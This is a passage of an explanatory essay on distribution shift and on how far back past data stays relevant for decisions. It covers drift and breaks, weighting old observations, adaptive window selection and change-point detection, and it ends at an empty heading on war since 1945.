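# How far back the relevant past extends for strategic decisions, and how distribution shift affects it

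## What makes past data relevant to a decision?

Anyone who learns from past data runs the risk that conditions have changed since it was recorded. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the conditions that produced the data and those in which a prediction or decision based on it will be used. Forecasters, generals and designers of trading software all have to judge how far back their evidence still applies, and the answer can differ between decisions even when the evidence is the same.

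A hypothetical grocery retailer has 200 shops and ten years of complete records. Eighteen months ago, a discount chain entered the country, and shoppers began comparing prices on their phones before buying. The retailer has to set tomorrow's prices, choose sites for next year's new shops, and decide whether to leave the country.

Tomorrow's prices depend on how many customers leave when coffee goes up by 5%. That response changed when the discounter arrived, so the eight and a half years of sales before then mostly describe a market that no longer exists. The retailer can manage largely without them, because 200 shops over eighteen months have produced more than 100,000 shop-days of newer evidence. It has little recent evidence for choosing new sites. It has opened only four shops since the discounter came, all too new to judge, and sixty before that. If parking and the number of nearby households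 still affect a shop's takings much as they did, the sixty older openings are good evidence, and nearly all the evidence there is. The retailer has never left a country, so its ten years of records contain no comparable case for that decision. It would have to look at what happened to other firms, perhaps decades ago.

Age alone doesn't determine whether data is relevant, because the same records are out of date for pricing but still current for choosing sites. If the government had rewritten its planning rules last spring, the data on old shop openings might be the worthless part instead.

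### Stationarity, drift and breaks

A process is stationary when the probabilities that govern it do not change over time, even if individual outcomes vary. Throws of a fair die are stationary. Nobody can predict the next throw, but throws from 1900 are as good a guide to it as throws from last week. The economists Hendry and Pretis write in *All Change! The Implications of Non-stationarity for Empirical Modelling, Forecasting and Policy* that if an economy were stationary, an analyst would not need to know whether figures came from 1860–1895 or 1960–1995. Their formal definition requires a finite mean and variance that both stay constant.

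Few real series meet that standard. Hendry and Pretis give the example of the average age at death in London, which was around 45 in the 1860s and is now closer to 80. The spread has also changed, since some people in the 1860s lived to twice the average age and nobody does today. Probabilities estimated in one period need not hold in another, and an event that once happened every hundred years can start to happen every decade.

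Old figures can still be useful. British real wages and productivity have both risen strongly since 1860, so the wage level of 1860 is no guide to the wage level now. But wages and productivity have moved closely together for most of that time, so someone who wants to know what tends to happen to wages when productivity rises may still learn something from the nineteenth century. It therefore helps to divide the past into regimes, which are periods during which the relationships that matter for a decision stay roughly the same. Two people can correctly divide the same series into different regimes if their decisions depend on different relationships.

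Regimes end through drift or a break. Drift is gradual change in the process that produces the data, such as the slow build-up of knowledge and better equipment; a break is sudden change, such as a war or a new law. Machine-learning papers often use "concept drift" for both. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) proposes formal definitions to replace the field's loose vocabulary, and these depend on lengths of time. A change counts as abrupt if it finishes within some maximum time, and a period counts as stable only if nothing changes for some minimum time, which the paper leaves open because it will differ from field to field. A tax reform that takes effect over six months is therefore drift to a shop that resets its prices every day, and a break to a government that revisits its tax code every ten years.

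A long record can mislead people after a break. In *Model misfires raise questions over training data*, the fund manager Michael Heldmann recalls that investment models trained on long histories failed "pretty spectacularly" in the markets of 2020. This is one manager's remark, and it doesn't show that a shorter history would have worked better, since the few years before 2020 included no comparable pandemic either.

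Old regimes can also return. Webb and colleagues distinguish the net change in a process between two dates from the total change along the way. If a process changes a lot and then returns almost to where it started, the net change is small, and data from before the changes may be usable again. In *Data Reuse in Non-Stationary Learning*, Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi (2026) study processes that jump among a small set of recurring states. They give the example of a cloud-computing provider, whose demand jumps when groups of users connect or disconnect and may return to an earlier pattern when the same groups come back. Last year's figures can then be a better guide than last week's, provided that the provider recognises the return. If it assigns observations to the wrong state, reusing them biases the estimate.

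The literature disagrees about whether seasonal change counts as drift. *CaDrift* (2026) gives the change of seasons as the most intuitive example of recurrent drift. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) reserves the word "drift" for unforeseeable change, so it treats hotter summers and cooler winters as part of the pattern. Which description fits depends mostly on what information the learner has. High December sales are no shift for a retailer who expects them from the calendar, but they would be one every winter for a pricing program designed without the date as an input.

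### A new mix of situations, or new consequences

Write X for the situation a decision-maker faces and Y for what follows. The probability of meeting a given situation and then seeing a given outcome is

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

where P(X) describes the mix of situations and P(Y | X) describes what follows from each of them. Either factor can change. Researchers usually call a change in P(X) alone covariate shift or virtual drift, and a change in P(Y | X) real drift.

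An invented case from foreign policy shows why the difference matters in practice. When a government threatens sanctions in a dispute, allies give way 60% of the time and rivals 20% of the time. In the past, 80% of its disputes were with allies, so threats worked 52% of the time (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2). Today 80% of its disputes are with rivals, so threats work 28% of the time (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2). The success rate has nearly halved because the mix of disputes has changed, even though allies and rivals respond as they did before. The old records are still reliable if the government looks up allies and rivals separately.

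Suppose instead that a new international payments network lets rivals trade out of the government's reach, and that they now give way only 5% of the time. The same situation now tends to lead to a different outcome. Rearranging the old cases can't fix this, because every past dispute with a rival took place under conditions that have ended. Webb and colleagues give a domestic example, in which a change in tax law may make a taxpayer noncompliant even though the taxpayer's affairs are exactly as they were.

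Researchers differ over which kind of change deserves more attention. Webb and colleagues report that one view is that changes in P(Y | X) matter most, because the model must be revised to stay accurate. Others answer that a change in the mix matters too, since it can make a once rare type of case common, which makes accuracy on that type more important. The sanctions example gives some support to the second view. If the government had faced only a handful of rivals in the past, its 20% figure would rest on very few cases, even if each one was valid.

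*Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) notes that the two changes often happen together. A change may also affect only part of the record. Webb and colleagues imagine a factory that makes two products in equal numbers, each with a 10% defect rate. The factory then improves one product, which lowers that product's defect rate to 5% and the overall rate to 7.5%. The past data is now out of date for the improved product but still valid for the other, even though the data for both is in the same files and has the same dates.

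### Tactics, strategy and public policy

Decisions also differ in how much usable history they can ever build up. The oldest vocabulary for this comes from war. Clausewitz, in *On War*, defined tactics as the use of military forces in combat and strategy as the use of combats for the object of the war. Above both stands the choice of the object. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Defence Doctrine* (2022) treats policy as a statement of intent that sets the ends, and strategy as the work of joining those ends to ways and means. The same ladder serves outside war, with time spans that are only rough orders of magnitude:

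| Level of decision | What someone decides | Time between comparable decisions | Time until the outcome appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics | How to carry out one engagement or task | Minutes to weeks | Minutes to weeks |
| Strategy | How to combine many engagements or tasks toward a goal | Months to years | Months to several years |
| Public policy | Which goals and rules to adopt | Years to decades | Years to decades |

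The decision interval is the typical time between two comparable decisions. If a record covers T years, the decision interval is d years and each outcome takes L years to appear, the record contains roughly (T − L) / d finished cases to learn from. The retailer's ten-year record contains about 3,650 days of finished pricing decisions. If the retailer picks new sites once a year and needs three years to tell whether a shop is profitable, the same record contains seven finished rounds of site selection. A state that reforms its pensions every fifteen years and waits twenty for the results would gather about five cases in a century. These counts assume that conditions stayed the same throughout. If the retailer counts only the time since the discounter arrived, it has about 550 days of pricing decisions and no finished rounds of site selection.

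The levels of decision overlap. Clausewitz considered the choice to march a column along one side of a river strategic if it expressed an intention to fight there, and the choice to take the ridge instead of the valley road tactical. He granted that some acts could be both. The UK Ministry of Defence gives each level its own time horizon in theory but acknowledges that the levels blur in practice, not least because political necessity sometimes leads those at the top to direct individual tactical actions. A decision's purpose is a better guide to its level than its size. A price cut to clear old stock is tactical, but the same cut is strategic if it is part of a campaign to drive out the discounter. The retailer's choice about leaving the country determines what the firm is trying to do there at all, so it is the business equivalent of public policy.

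In reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems by trial and reward, a "policy" is the rule the system uses to pick actions. This technical sense is unrelated to public policy. A program that sets the price of coffee from the stock level, the day of the week and a rival's price is following a learned policy, while a government cap on the price of bread is a public policy. A learned policy can operate at any level of decision, and the term doesn't imply breadth or a long horizon.

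### One event, many reference classes

To use the past, a decision-maker has to decide which past cases resemble the present one. Those cases form a reference class, and the frequency of an outcome within the class is its base rate. But a single event belongs to many classes, and its probability can change with the class chosen. The philosopher Hájek describes this problem in *The reference class problem is your problem too*.

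The retailer faces this problem as soon as it looks into leaving. Suppose it finds sixty foreign retailers that left a country, of which thirty-six (60%) were better off three years later. Of the twenty that were grocers, eight (40%) were better off. Of the five that left after a discounter had moved in, four (80%) were better off. Only one was a grocer that left after a discounter had moved in, and it did badly. The retailer belongs to all four classes. Their base rates are all correct but range from 0% to 80%, and the class that fits the retailer best has only one member.

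This problem arises for people who equate probability with frequency, but Hájek argues that other interpretations of probability, including the one that treats it as a degree of belief, run into versions of it too.

A look-back window, the stretch of recent history that a learner uses while discarding everything older, is a reference class defined only by date. Dates are easy to apply, and they are often a proxy for something else. Clausewitz thought that only wars since the War of the Austrian Succession, in the 1740s, closely resembled those of his own day. He chose that cutoff because of weapons, since in the War of the Spanish Succession, at the start of that century, firearms were still too crude and cavalry was still the most important arm. He also thought the remote past was less useless for broad questions than for details, an early suggestion that how long experience stays relevant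 may depend on how general the question is.

How a person describes past cases also affects which kind of shift they see. Someone who groups every case in the sanctions example under "dispute" will find that the success rate of threats fell from 52% to 28%, and will conclude that threats have become less effective. Someone who separates allies from rivals will find that the success rate within each group stayed the same and only the mix of the two changed. A pattern that seems to have ended may return under a better description, which is worth checking before discarding the old data.

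### A working definition of relevance

All this suggests a definition tied to the use of the data instead of their age: old data are relevant if using them lowers the expected error of this particular decision. If N stands for the recent data and O for the old, then O is relevant when

expected error using N and O < expected error using N alone.

"Error" here covers both a wrong forecast and the loss from a poor choice, and either can occur without the other. A forecast based on shop records from ten years ago may be badly wrong about what a new shop will earn today but still rank two possible sites correctly. The records are then relevant to choosing a site, but using them to tell the bank how much the shop will earn may do harm.

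Relevance in this sense depends on what other data the learner has. Records of sixty slightly dated shop openings are very useful to a learner with only four recent ones, but would add little for a learner with six hundred. *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage* (2022) similarly measures the value of an old dataset by the amount of current data that would give a model the same prediction error. By this measure, data can lose value gradually. Valavi (2022), in *Time and the Value of Data*, argues that when relevance decays, a limited amount of recent data can be worth more than an unlimited amount of older data.

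How far back to look also depends on the model. A complex model needs more cases than a simple one to keep chance from distorting its estimates, which is a reason to use older data. But data from the distant past may mislead the model because conditions have changed. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025) focuses on this tension.

The definition uses expected error to exclude luck. A general who copies a plan from an ancient battle and wins has not shown that the battle was relevant, because he may have been lucky. But this also makes the definition hard to apply, because expected error is an average over current probabilities, which the decision-maker doesn't know and is consulting the past to learn.

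## How much history should a learner use when conditions change?

If a learner knew how fast conditions were changing, it could calculate how far back to look. A longer window averages out more of the random noise in individual observations, but it also includes more observations from conditions that have since changed. The window is the best length when adding one more old observation would do as much harm as good.

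### Steady drift

In the simplest case, a learner estimates the current average of something, such as a shop's daily sales, by taking the plain mean of the last n observations. Each observation is the true average for its day plus random noise with variance s². The true average rises by a small amount d each day.

Noise alone would give the estimate a variance of s²/n, which shrinks as the window grows. But the observations in the window are about n/2 periods old on average, so their mean lags behind the current level by about dn/2. Squaring the lag and adding it to the variance gives

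expected squared error ≈ s²/n + d²n²/4

To find the minimum, set the derivative with respect to n to zero. This gives −s²/n² + d²n/2 = 0, so n³ = 2s²/d² and

best n = (2s²/d²)^(1/3)

If s = 1 and d = 0.001, the average moves each day by a thousandth of the typical daily noise, which is far too little to notice. Under the formula, a learner should still use only the last 126 observations.

| Observations used | Error from noise | Error from drift | Total |
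|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0500 | 0.0001 | 0.050 |
| 63 | 0.0159 | 0.0010 | 0.017 |
| 126 | 0.0079 | 0.0040 | 0.012 |
| 252 | 0.0040 | 0.0159 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.2500 | 0.251 |

A learner who uses 1,000 observations does five times worse than one who uses 20, and probably won't realise it. The usual standard error formula includes only noise, so it would give an uncertainty of about 0.03 for the 1,000-day mean, when the mean is off by about 0.5.

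The table also has some good news, which is that the window doesn't have to be exactly right. Half the best length raises the error by about 40%, and double the best length raises it by about 67%. If in doubt, it is safer to be somewhat too short than too long by the same factor. The cube root helps as well: drift that is eight times faster shortens the best window only by a factor of four, from 126 to about 31. (The d in the formula is the drift between one observation and the next, so it is larger when comparable decisions are rare.)

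The formula depends heavily on the drift always going in the same direction. If the average instead took a random step up or down each day, with a typical size of 0.001, many of the steps would cancel out, and the best window would be about √3 × s/d, or roughly 1,700 observations. A learner therefore needs to know whether changes accumulate, as well as how large they are.

### One sudden break

After a sudden break, discarding all the earlier data is often a mistake. Suppose the learner has n observations since the break and m from before it, and the true averages before and after differ by g.

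A learner who uses only the new observations has an expected squared error of s²/n. Pooling all the observations reduces the noise to s²/(n + m), but the old ones pull the estimate away from the current average by mg/(n + m). Pooling is better when

m²g²/(n + m)² + s²/(n + m) < s²/n

which simplifies to

g² < s²(1/n + 1/m)

With five new observations and fifty old ones, the right-hand side is 0.22s², so the old data help unless the two regimes differ by more than about 0.47 standard deviations of the noise.

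The grocery retailer from the previous section has four shops that opened after the discounter arrived and sixty that opened earlier. Once the four have been trading long enough to judge, the same rule gives a break-even gap of about 0.52 standard deviations. If the yearly profits of new shops have a standard deviation of £200,000, including the sixty older openings improves the retailer's estimate of average profit unless that average has shifted by more than about £103,000.

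The break-even gap depends mostly on how much new data there is, so old data become dispensable mainly because new data accumulate. With five new observations, even a million old ones would lower the gap only from 0.47 to 0.45. With fifty new and fifty old observations, the gap falls to 0.2.

The learner doesn't know the gap and has to estimate it from the same observations. The standard error of that estimate is s√(1/n + 1/m), which is exactly the break-even gap. The data are therefore least able to settle the choice when it is closest, whatever test for a break the learner applies.

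### Giving old data less weight

A learner doesn't have to choose between keeping old data and discarding them. Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, worked out how much weight each past observation should get to make the expected squared error of the next forecast as small as possible. After a single break, all observations from the same regime should get the same weight, however old they are, and each old observation should count for

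1/(1 + mg²/s²)

of a new one. With five new observations, fifty old ones and a gap of 0.47 standard deviations, each old observation counts for a twelfth of a new one. At this gap, pooling everything and discarding the old data are equally good, with a squared error of 0.20s² each. The optimal weights bring the error down to 0.11s².

Their formula also implies that any number of old observations is worth at most s²/g² new ones. That limit is 100 new observations if the regimes differ by a tenth of a standard deviation, but only one if they differ by a full standard deviation.

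Weighting therefore improves most on discarding old data when breaks are small. Pesaran and colleagues calculated forecast errors for a series of 100 observations with a break just before the last five. When the break was half a standard deviation, discarding the old data reduced the error by 3% compared with weighting all observations equally, and optimal weighting reduced it by 10%. When the break was two standard deviations, both methods reduced it by 74%.

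When conditions change gradually, the weights on past observations should fade gradually too. If the average wanders at random, the best weights are close to those of exponential smoothing, in which each observation gets a fixed fraction of the weight of the one after it. When the random steps are about a twentieth as large as the noise, a fade of 5% per period is suitable, and an observation's weight halves after 13 or 14 periods. When the steps are about a fiftieth as large as the noise, a 2% fade is suitable, and halving takes 34 periods. But gradual fading works poorly after a sudden break. In the example with a gap of two standard deviations, a 5% fade reduced the error by only 13%.

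After several breaks, the best estimate may not give the newest regime the most weight. Suppose sales averaged 110 a day in one period, then 80 in the next, and have averaged 100 since last week. The recent figures are noisy, so including older ones can help, but those from the period at 80 pull the estimate down. Giving extra weight to the period at 110 can offset this, but it requires good knowledge of the regimes, which the learner usually lacks.

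Estimates of a break's date and size tend to be imprecise, and Pesaran and colleagues found that relying on them can make forecasts considerably worse. They therefore also derived "robust" weights, which average the optimal weights over all possible break dates. They tested these by forecasting economic growth in nine industrial economies from 1994 to 2009, using the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates as the predictor. Methods that relied on estimated break dates did poorly, while the robust weights improved most on weighting all observations equally. In their simulations, estimated break dates were useful when the break was large, because large breaks are easy to date.

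### Letting recent results choose the window

The methods so far require the learner to know the size of the drift or the gap. Huang and Wang (2023), in *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity*, proposed a way to choose the window without knowing either. The learner prefers a longer window, because it gives steadier estimates, unless it does significantly worse on recent data.

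In each period, the procedure works as follows:

1. For each candidate window, find the decision that would have worked best on the data in that window.
2. Take the decision from a longer window and calculate how well it would have done on the data in each shorter window.
3. Compare this with the decision fitted to the shorter window itself. The longer window fails if its decision does worse by more than a threshold, which allows for the amount of noise in a window of that length.
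4. Use the longest window that passes all its comparisons.

Imagine a hospital whose weekly number of patients varies by about 10 through chance. The average was 130 over the last two weeks, 126 over the last four and 100 over the last eight. A plan for 126 patients would have been off by 4 on average over the last two weeks, which chance easily explains, so the four-week window passes. A plan for 100 would have been off by 26 over the last four weeks, which chance doesn't explain, so the eight-week window fails. If all longer windows fail too, the hospital plans with four weeks of data.

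Huang and Wang judge the method by its regret, the total extra loss compared with someone who knew the true probabilities in every period. To bound the regret, they divide history into nearly stationary stretches, within which the best decision moves by no more than roughly the error in estimating it from that much data. This test is close to the pooling rule, where old data helped as long as the gap was smaller than the error in estimating it.

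When each period's expected loss has a single, well-defined minimum, the regret grows in proportion to the number of such stretches, apart from logarithmic factors. The learner doesn't need to know how many there are. Huang and Wang also prove that no method can guarantee a better rate for all problems of this kind. Each new stretch therefore adds a roughly fixed amount of regret, because the learner has to learn it. If every period starts a new stretch, the guarantee is useless, because the learner never gets to use what it has learned.

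This way of counting ignores movement that doesn't matter. An average that rises slightly one day and falls by the same amount the next may cover a great distance over the years, but the whole record can still count as one stretch. A few large, lasting moves can cover the same total distance and split the record into many stretches.

Huang and Wang tested the method on two sets of real data. In the first, a planner scheduled nurses each week based on emergency-department visits for vomiting in New York City from 2019 to 2023. They assumed one nurse for every three visits and set the cost of a missing nurse at more than twice that of a surplus one. The adaptive method cost 3% to 64% less than the seven fixed windows they tried, which ranged from one week to 208 weeks. Using more than six months of data cost twice as much as using only the previous week.

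The second test was to predict daily electricity demand in the Australian state of Victoria between 2016 and 2020 from temperature, rainfall and sunshine. The best of the fixed windows was 30 days, and the adaptive method did about as well.

The method's gain over the best fixed window was small in one case and about zero in the other. But Huang and Wang could identify that window only afterwards, by trying all the fixed windows on the full record. A planner who has to pick one in advance may well pick a bad one, and the method mostly protects against that.

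The method has two weaknesses. First, to save computation, the version Huang and Wang tested permanently drops all data older than the window it last chose, so the next window can be at most one period longer. This is a problem when old regimes return. For example, a cloud-computing provider of the kind Gafni and colleagues describe would delete its records of old customers' demand, then need them when those customers came back. Second, the right size for the threshold depends on how noisy the data are, which the learner may not know. Huang and Wang used a multiplier of 10 for electricity and 5 for nurse staffing.

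*Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (Li, Lyu and Wang, 2026) describes a way to calculate the threshold from the data. The method draws many random samples from the observations in the shorter window, fits a decision to each sample, and records how much worse these decisions do on the original observations. The differences come from chance alone, so a high percentile of them, such as the 90th, can serve as the threshold.

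They used the method to forecast how large a portfolio's losses could be on bad days. Banks usually make such forecasts with a fixed window, often 250 or 500 trading days. On real market data, both the new method and Huang and Wang's original had lower total forecasting losses than fixed windows. Both also responded faster to the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic than fixed windows, which reacted only after a substantial delay. In simulations, the calculated threshold often improved on the original one, but not in every setting.

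Li and colleagues also recommend a minimum window length, because very short windows give unstable estimates. The minimum limits how fast the method can react to a break. If it is 50 days, every window will include data from before the break until 50 days have passed.

### Why complex models need more history

The calculations so far mostly concern a single average. Complex models, as noted earlier, need more cases and so have to rely on older ones. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* expresses the trade-off as a bound on the model's error with three parts:

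- **Misfit:** how far even the best model of the chosen type is from the truth. A more complex type of model usually has less misfit.
- **Estimation error:** how much chance distorts the fitted model. It rises with complexity and falls with the length of the window.
- **Change:** the largest difference between current conditions and those of any period in the window. It can only grow as the window gets longer.

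A learner who picks a type of model first and a window afterwards can end up with a bad combination. The paper illustrates this with a relationship that is almost a straight line but has a small wave in it. The wave has height γ, and the slope of the line changes by η every period. A straight-line model misses the wave. Its best window is about η^(−1/2) periods, and its error is about γ² + η^(1/2). A flexible model can capture the wave, but it needs a window of about η^(−3/5) periods and has an error of about η^(2/5). (The exponents differ from those in the drift formula because this bound adds the amount of change itself, where the earlier formula squared it.)

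With η = 0.0001, and ignoring constant factors, the straight line needs about 100 periods of data and the flexible model about 250. If the wave's height is 0.1, the straight line's error is about 0.020 and the flexible model's is 0.025, so the straight line is more accurate even though its shape is wrong. If the height is 0.3, the straight line's error rises to 0.10 and the flexible model is clearly better. Faster drift favours simpler models.

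The researchers then tested whether choosing the model and window together helps to predict US stock returns. They used daily returns from September 1987 onward for portfolios of shares in 17 industries, and made forecasts from January 1990 to November 2016. The models had 129 predictors, including economic indicators, past industry returns, and the returns of portfolios based on company characteristics.

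Every month, they fitted several kinds of linear model and random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, each on training windows ranging from one month to all available history. They held back 20% of the trading days to compare the models. Their adaptive method compared the models two at a time and chose how many months of held-back data to use for each pair. For comparison, they also selected models by their results over a fixed number of past months. The "window" in the results below is the stretch of history used to choose between models. Each method could still choose a model trained on a shorter or longer period.

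The scores measure how much smaller the forecaster's squared error was than the error from always predicting a return of zero. A score of 0.049 means 4.9% smaller, and a negative score means that predicting zero would have been better.

| Selection method | 1990–2016 | Recession of 1990 | Recession of 2001 | Financial crisis, 2007–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.049 | 0.027 | 0.125 | 0.041 |
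| Last 32 months | 0.022 | 0.009 | 0.096 | −0.001 |
| Last 128 months | 0.041 | −0.031 | 0.123 | 0.035 |
| All history (up to 512 months) | 0.043 | −0.031 | 0.117 | 0.039 |
| Cross-validation on last 36 months | 0.035 | −0.009 | 0.071 | 0.014 |
| Model that switches between two regimes | −0.026 | −0.441 | 0.081 | −0.008 |

Over the whole period, the adaptive method scored 14% higher than the best fixed window. The absolute difference was only 0.006, but small improvements can be valuable in investing. A portfolio based on the adaptive forecasts earned a monthly return of 0.33 per unit of risk, compared with 0.30 for the best alternative.

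The long windows failed in the recession of 1990, which began around the time Iraq invaded Kuwait. Selecting models on all available history gave worse forecasts than predicting zero, while the adaptive method did better than predicting zero. The researchers attribute this to the oil shock, which had no precedent in their data. But the data went back less than three years when the recession began, so even the "long" windows were short. The 32-month window left out at most the five earliest months, which included the stock-market crash of October 1987. The failure may reflect that crash as much as a general problem with old data.

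The recession of 2001 combined the collapse of technology shares with the attacks of September 11. The adaptive method again scored highest, but the 128-month window came close, at 0.123 against 0.125. In the financial crisis, the window with all available history nearly matched the adaptive method, at 0.039 against 0.041. The researchers note that this recession lasted 20 months, long enough for the fixed windows to fill up with data from the crisis.

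The shortest of the three fixed windows did worst in both of these recessions, although old data might seem least useful in a crisis. The researchers suggest two reasons. Returns are so volatile in a crisis that a few months of data can't reliably show which model is better. A long window may also include earlier crises, which can be a better match for the current one than the calm months just before it.

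The adaptive method did best in all three recessions, and its advantage held across most industries, but three recessions are not much evidence. Industries also tend to rise and fall together in a crisis, so the 17 industries are not 17 independent tests. The study better supports the more modest claim that no fixed window was best throughout. Of the three fixed windows, the 32-month window did best in 1990, the 128-month window in 2001, and the longest window in the financial crisis.

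Economic forecasters face a similar problem. They often base forecasts on a few hidden "factors", such as the general state of the economy, that summarise hundreds of statistics. Djogbenou (2026), in *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities*, shows that estimating these factors adds another error, which also depends on the window. The right window may therefore be different from what it would be if forecasters could observe the factors directly. His method for choosing the window accounts for this error, and it substantially reduced forecast errors in simulations. He assumes that relationships change smoothly, and he hasn't tested the method on real data.

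### The risk of a calm window

A short window can also leave out the kinds of event a forecaster most needs to allow for. In *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns*, Pesaran and Smith (2024) note that many people in finance estimate their models on the last 60 or 120 months. Before the financial crisis, those months had been calm, so the models understated how uncertain the future was.

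The Bank of England faced this criticism in May 2023. The chair of a parliamentary committee asked its chief economist, Huw Pill, why an institution more than 300 years old looked only at the last 30 years when assessing the risks to inflation. Pill answered that the policy regime had been different in those 30 years because the Bank had been targeting a set rate of inflation. Pesaran and Smith add that the period up to 2019 was also unusual in having no large shocks like the pandemic or the effects of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In February 2022, the Bank had forecast inflation of 5.5% for the first quarter of 2023, but the actual rate was 10.2%.

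The last 30 years may be the best guide to how the Bank's own decisions affect inflation, while the 1970s and 1980s are a better guide to how large shocks can get. A forecaster could use a short window to estimate the effects of policy and a long one to estimate the size of shocks. Nobody has shown that this would have corrected the 2022 forecast, and other central banks made similar errors.

### What the methods assume

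Pesaran and Smith conclude that there seems to be no fully satisfactory way to choose windows or weights. All the methods above depend on conditions, some of which are hard to meet outside settings like hospitals and stock markets.

The adaptive methods all treat the most recent data as the best available evidence about the next period. If a break happens tomorrow, they will be as wrong as any other method on the first day. Huang and Wang's guarantee accounts for this by adding a penalty for every jump between regimes.

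Most of the theory also assumes that observations from different periods are independent. But a bad week for a hospital often follows another bad week, and ten similar weeks contain less information than ten unrelated ones. A learner who ignores this will underestimate the noise and tend to choose a window that is too short. Li and colleagues partly address this by resampling whole blocks of consecutive days instead of single days.

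Another condition is that the learner can work out afterwards how every alternative would have done. Once a hospital knows how many patients came, it can calculate what any number of nurses would have cost. The retailer can't make this kind of comparison, because it sees the profits of the shops it opened but not what the sites it turned down would have earned. Huang and Wang leave this kind of partial feedback to future research.

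Above all, the methods need many recent observations. The nurse-staffing test had about 260 weeks of data, the electricity test had 1,760 days, and the stock-return study had new data every trading day. The retailer has a similar amount of data on its prices but only four recent shop openings. With so few cases, a test that rejects only windows that do significantly worse will reject almost none, so the learner ends up using all the data by default. In the earlier example with five new observations and fifty old ones, pooling does harm once the gap exceeds 0.47 standard deviations. But a learner that rejects the old data only when the estimated gap is more than two standard errors will usually keep them until the true gap is about 0.94 standard deviations.

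## How long does it take to know that an old pattern has ended?

The methods in the previous section choose a window without dating the break, but some decisions depend on whether a break has occurred. A government that plans its army around the risk of a large war wants to know whether that risk has fallen since 1945, because a mistake in either direction has serious consequences.

In statistics, a change-point is the moment when a process changes. The detection delay is the time between the change-point and when there is enough data to conclude that the process has changed. This delay may be a few weeks for events that happen every day, but it can be centuries for events that happen once a decade.

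### The cumulative sum test

The statistician E. S. Page introduced the cumulative sum test in 1954. Suppose the machines in a factory break down once a day on average, at random, and the manager wants to notice if that rate ever halves. The test keeps a running score:

1. Each day, divide the probability of that day's breakdowns under the new rate by their probability under the old rate, and take the natural logarithm. With these two rates, every day adds 0.5 and every breakdown subtracts 0.69.
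2. Add the result to the score.
3. If the score falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A threshold of 3.0, the logarithm of 20, means that the observations since the last reset are 20 times as probable under the new rate as under the old one.

If the manager counts 0, 1, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0 breakdowns over twelve days, the score climbs to 1.3 by the fourth day. It drops to 0.4 after the two breakdowns on the fifth day and reaches 3.2 on the twelfth, which triggers the alarm.

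The reset prevents a long history under the old rate from counting against any later change. Without it, a year of normal breakdowns would leave the score at about −70, and the score would take roughly 460 days at the new rate to get back to zero.

### Why rare events take so long

Once the rate has halved, the score gains 0.5 a day and loses 0.69 about every other day, so it rises by 0.153 a day on average. This is the information gained per day. Dividing the evidence required by that figure gives a rough detection delay:

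delay ≈ ln(evidence required) / information gained per unit of time

If the event used to happen once a day, the information gained is 0.153 a day, and it takes about 20 days (3.0 / 0.153) to reach evidence of 20 to 1. If it used to happen once a decade, the information gained is only 0.0153 a year, and the same evidence takes about 195 years.

The formula works for other changes too. If r is the new rate divided by the old one, the information gained per old interval is 1 − r + r ln r.

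| Change in the rate | Delay if the old rate was one a day | Delay if the old rate was one a decade |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 10% | 579 days | 5,790 years |
| Halves | 20 days | 195 years |
| Doubles | 8 days | 78 years |
| Falls by 90% | 4.5 days | 45 years |
| Events stop entirely | 3 days | 30 years |

The number of events needed is the same in both columns, but the time they take to happen differs. To detect that the rate has halved, the learner has to watch for about twenty of the old intervals, in which roughly ten events will happen. Even if a once-a-decade event has stopped for good, a careful observer needs 30 years without one to say so with this much confidence.

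These figures are optimistic because they assume that the learner knows the old rate exactly and is looking for the change that actually happened. Someone who has to estimate the old rate from a few cases, or who doesn't know what kind of change to look for, will usually need longer.

### The price of a faster alarm

A lower threshold shortens the delay but causes more false alarms. For the factory, the averages are roughly as follows if the manager updates the score continuously:

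| Evidence required | Detection delay | Time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 1 | 15 days | 108 days |
| 100 to 1 | 25 days | 620 days |
| 1,000 to 1 | 40 days | 18 years |

(The 15 days in the top row are fewer than the 20 given by the formula because resets cancel some of the early losses.)

For the factory, stronger evidence is worth the longer wait. Raising the requirement from 20 to 1 to 1,000 to 1 makes false alarms 60 times rarer and less than triples the delay, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the evidence required. For once-a-decade events, though, the same change means waiting about 400 years instead of 150. Policymakers can't wait that long, so in practice they have to accept weaker evidence or find some other kind.

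### Keeping a probability for every possible age

The cumulative sum test gives a yes or no answer. Bayesian online change-point detection instead keeps a probability for each possible age of the current regime, and updates all of them after every observation:

1. For each possible age, predict the next observation using only the data from that many periods back.
2. When the observation arrives, multiply the probability of each age by the probability that its prediction gave to what happened.
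3. Allow for a new regime. If regimes end with a probability of 5% per period, move 5% of the total to age zero and make every other age one period older.
4. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one.

Suppose a government's threats of sanctions worked in ten disputes in a row and then failed in three. The government assumes a 5% chance that the success rate changes between one dispute and the next, and after a change it initially treats every possible new rate as equally likely.

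| Failures so far | Probability that one regime covers the whole record | Probability that a new regime began with the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | – |
| 1 | 55% | 21% |
| 2 | 25% | 42% |
| 3 | 9% | 55% |

(The remaining probability belongs to regimes that began at other times.)

The method averages the predictions for all possible ages, weighted by their probabilities, so it doesn't have to pick a date before making a forecast. After three failures, it gives the next threat a 32% chance of working. The estimate would be 73% using the whole record and 20% using only the last three disputes.

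The weak point is the assumed 5%, because the government's conclusion depends heavily on it. If the government thought regimes ended only 0.5% of the time, the same three failures would leave a probability of almost 60% that nothing had changed. A factory can estimate this number from thousands of observations in its records, but a government with only thirteen disputes has to get it from another source.

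### Has war declined since 1945?

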